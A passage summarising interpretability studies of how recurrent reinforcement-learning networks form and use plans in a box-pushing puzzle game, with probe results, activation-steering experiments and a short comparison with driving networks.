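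*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied a recurrent network that had learned the game from reward alone, without a built-in model. The network passes the board through the same three layers three times before each move. Probes could read two predictions for each square from the network's activations: the direction from which the player would next step onto it, and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Together, these predictions form a plan for the whole board.

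To test whether the plan affected the network's moves, the researchers built 200 levels in which the player could take a short or a long route, and another 200 in which a box could take either of two routes. They altered the activations to mark the short route as unused and to point towards the start of the long one. When they did this in the last layer, the player took the long route 98.8 percent of the time, compared with 27.8 percent for alterations in random directions. For boxes, the figures were 80.6 and 4.1 percent.

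When the network had to wait five steps before moving, its plans came to match its later moves more closely. The ability to solve more levels with extra time appeared at about the same point in training as the plans. The network also formed plans for levels with more boxes and targets than it had trained on, and revised them when walls appeared or disappeared, though the kind of goal was always the same.

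Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of how a similar network plans. Its memory has 96 channels, each a grid of activations matching the board, and 59 of them hold the plan. In a channel for moving boxes right, for example, a high activation on a square means the player will push a box on that square to the right. Clearing the stored contents of these 59 channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6 percent, compared with 10.5 percent for the other 37.

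The network builds its plan roughly as follows:

1. It marks short pieces of path next to the boxes and targets.
2. Small sets of weights extend each piece one square at a time, forward from boxes and backward from targets. Other weights add turns.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activations, which spread back along a path and erase the part that leads into the obstacle.
4. If two paths require different moves from the same square, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

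The weights that extend a path encode how each move changes a position, so Taufeeque and colleagues describe them as part of a learned transition model. The network uses them to build its plan, and the plan determines its moves. This is more direct evidence that a network consults a model than any of the other studies provide, although the researchers found only some components of a full model. They also present the network as an example of the learned optimizers that Hubinger and colleagues described.

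The network evaluates plans by a simpler criterion than the reward it was trained on. Each step reduces the reward slightly, but the activations that hold the plan don't reflect path length. The network still tends to choose shorter paths because they connect a box to a target sooner.

The same weights operate on every square, so a small rule can work across the whole board. The network had trained only on ten-by-ten boards, but when the researchers made the path-extending weights 1.4 times stronger, it solved a level on a 40-by-40 board. This resembles the test of making one local edit, although the rules of the game stayed the same. The architecture's shared weights and repeated processing may have encouraged planning more than any shortage of capacity did. But Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a more conventional network without recurrence.

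The evidence is less detailed for networks that drive cars. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes experiments that altered three networks' internal predictions about nearby vehicles. This changed the networks' own planned paths in 113 of 181 cases, so the predictions influence the driving. But they concern what other vehicles will do, and a rule such as "brake if the car ahead is about to slow down" would use such a prediction without predicting the effect of braking.
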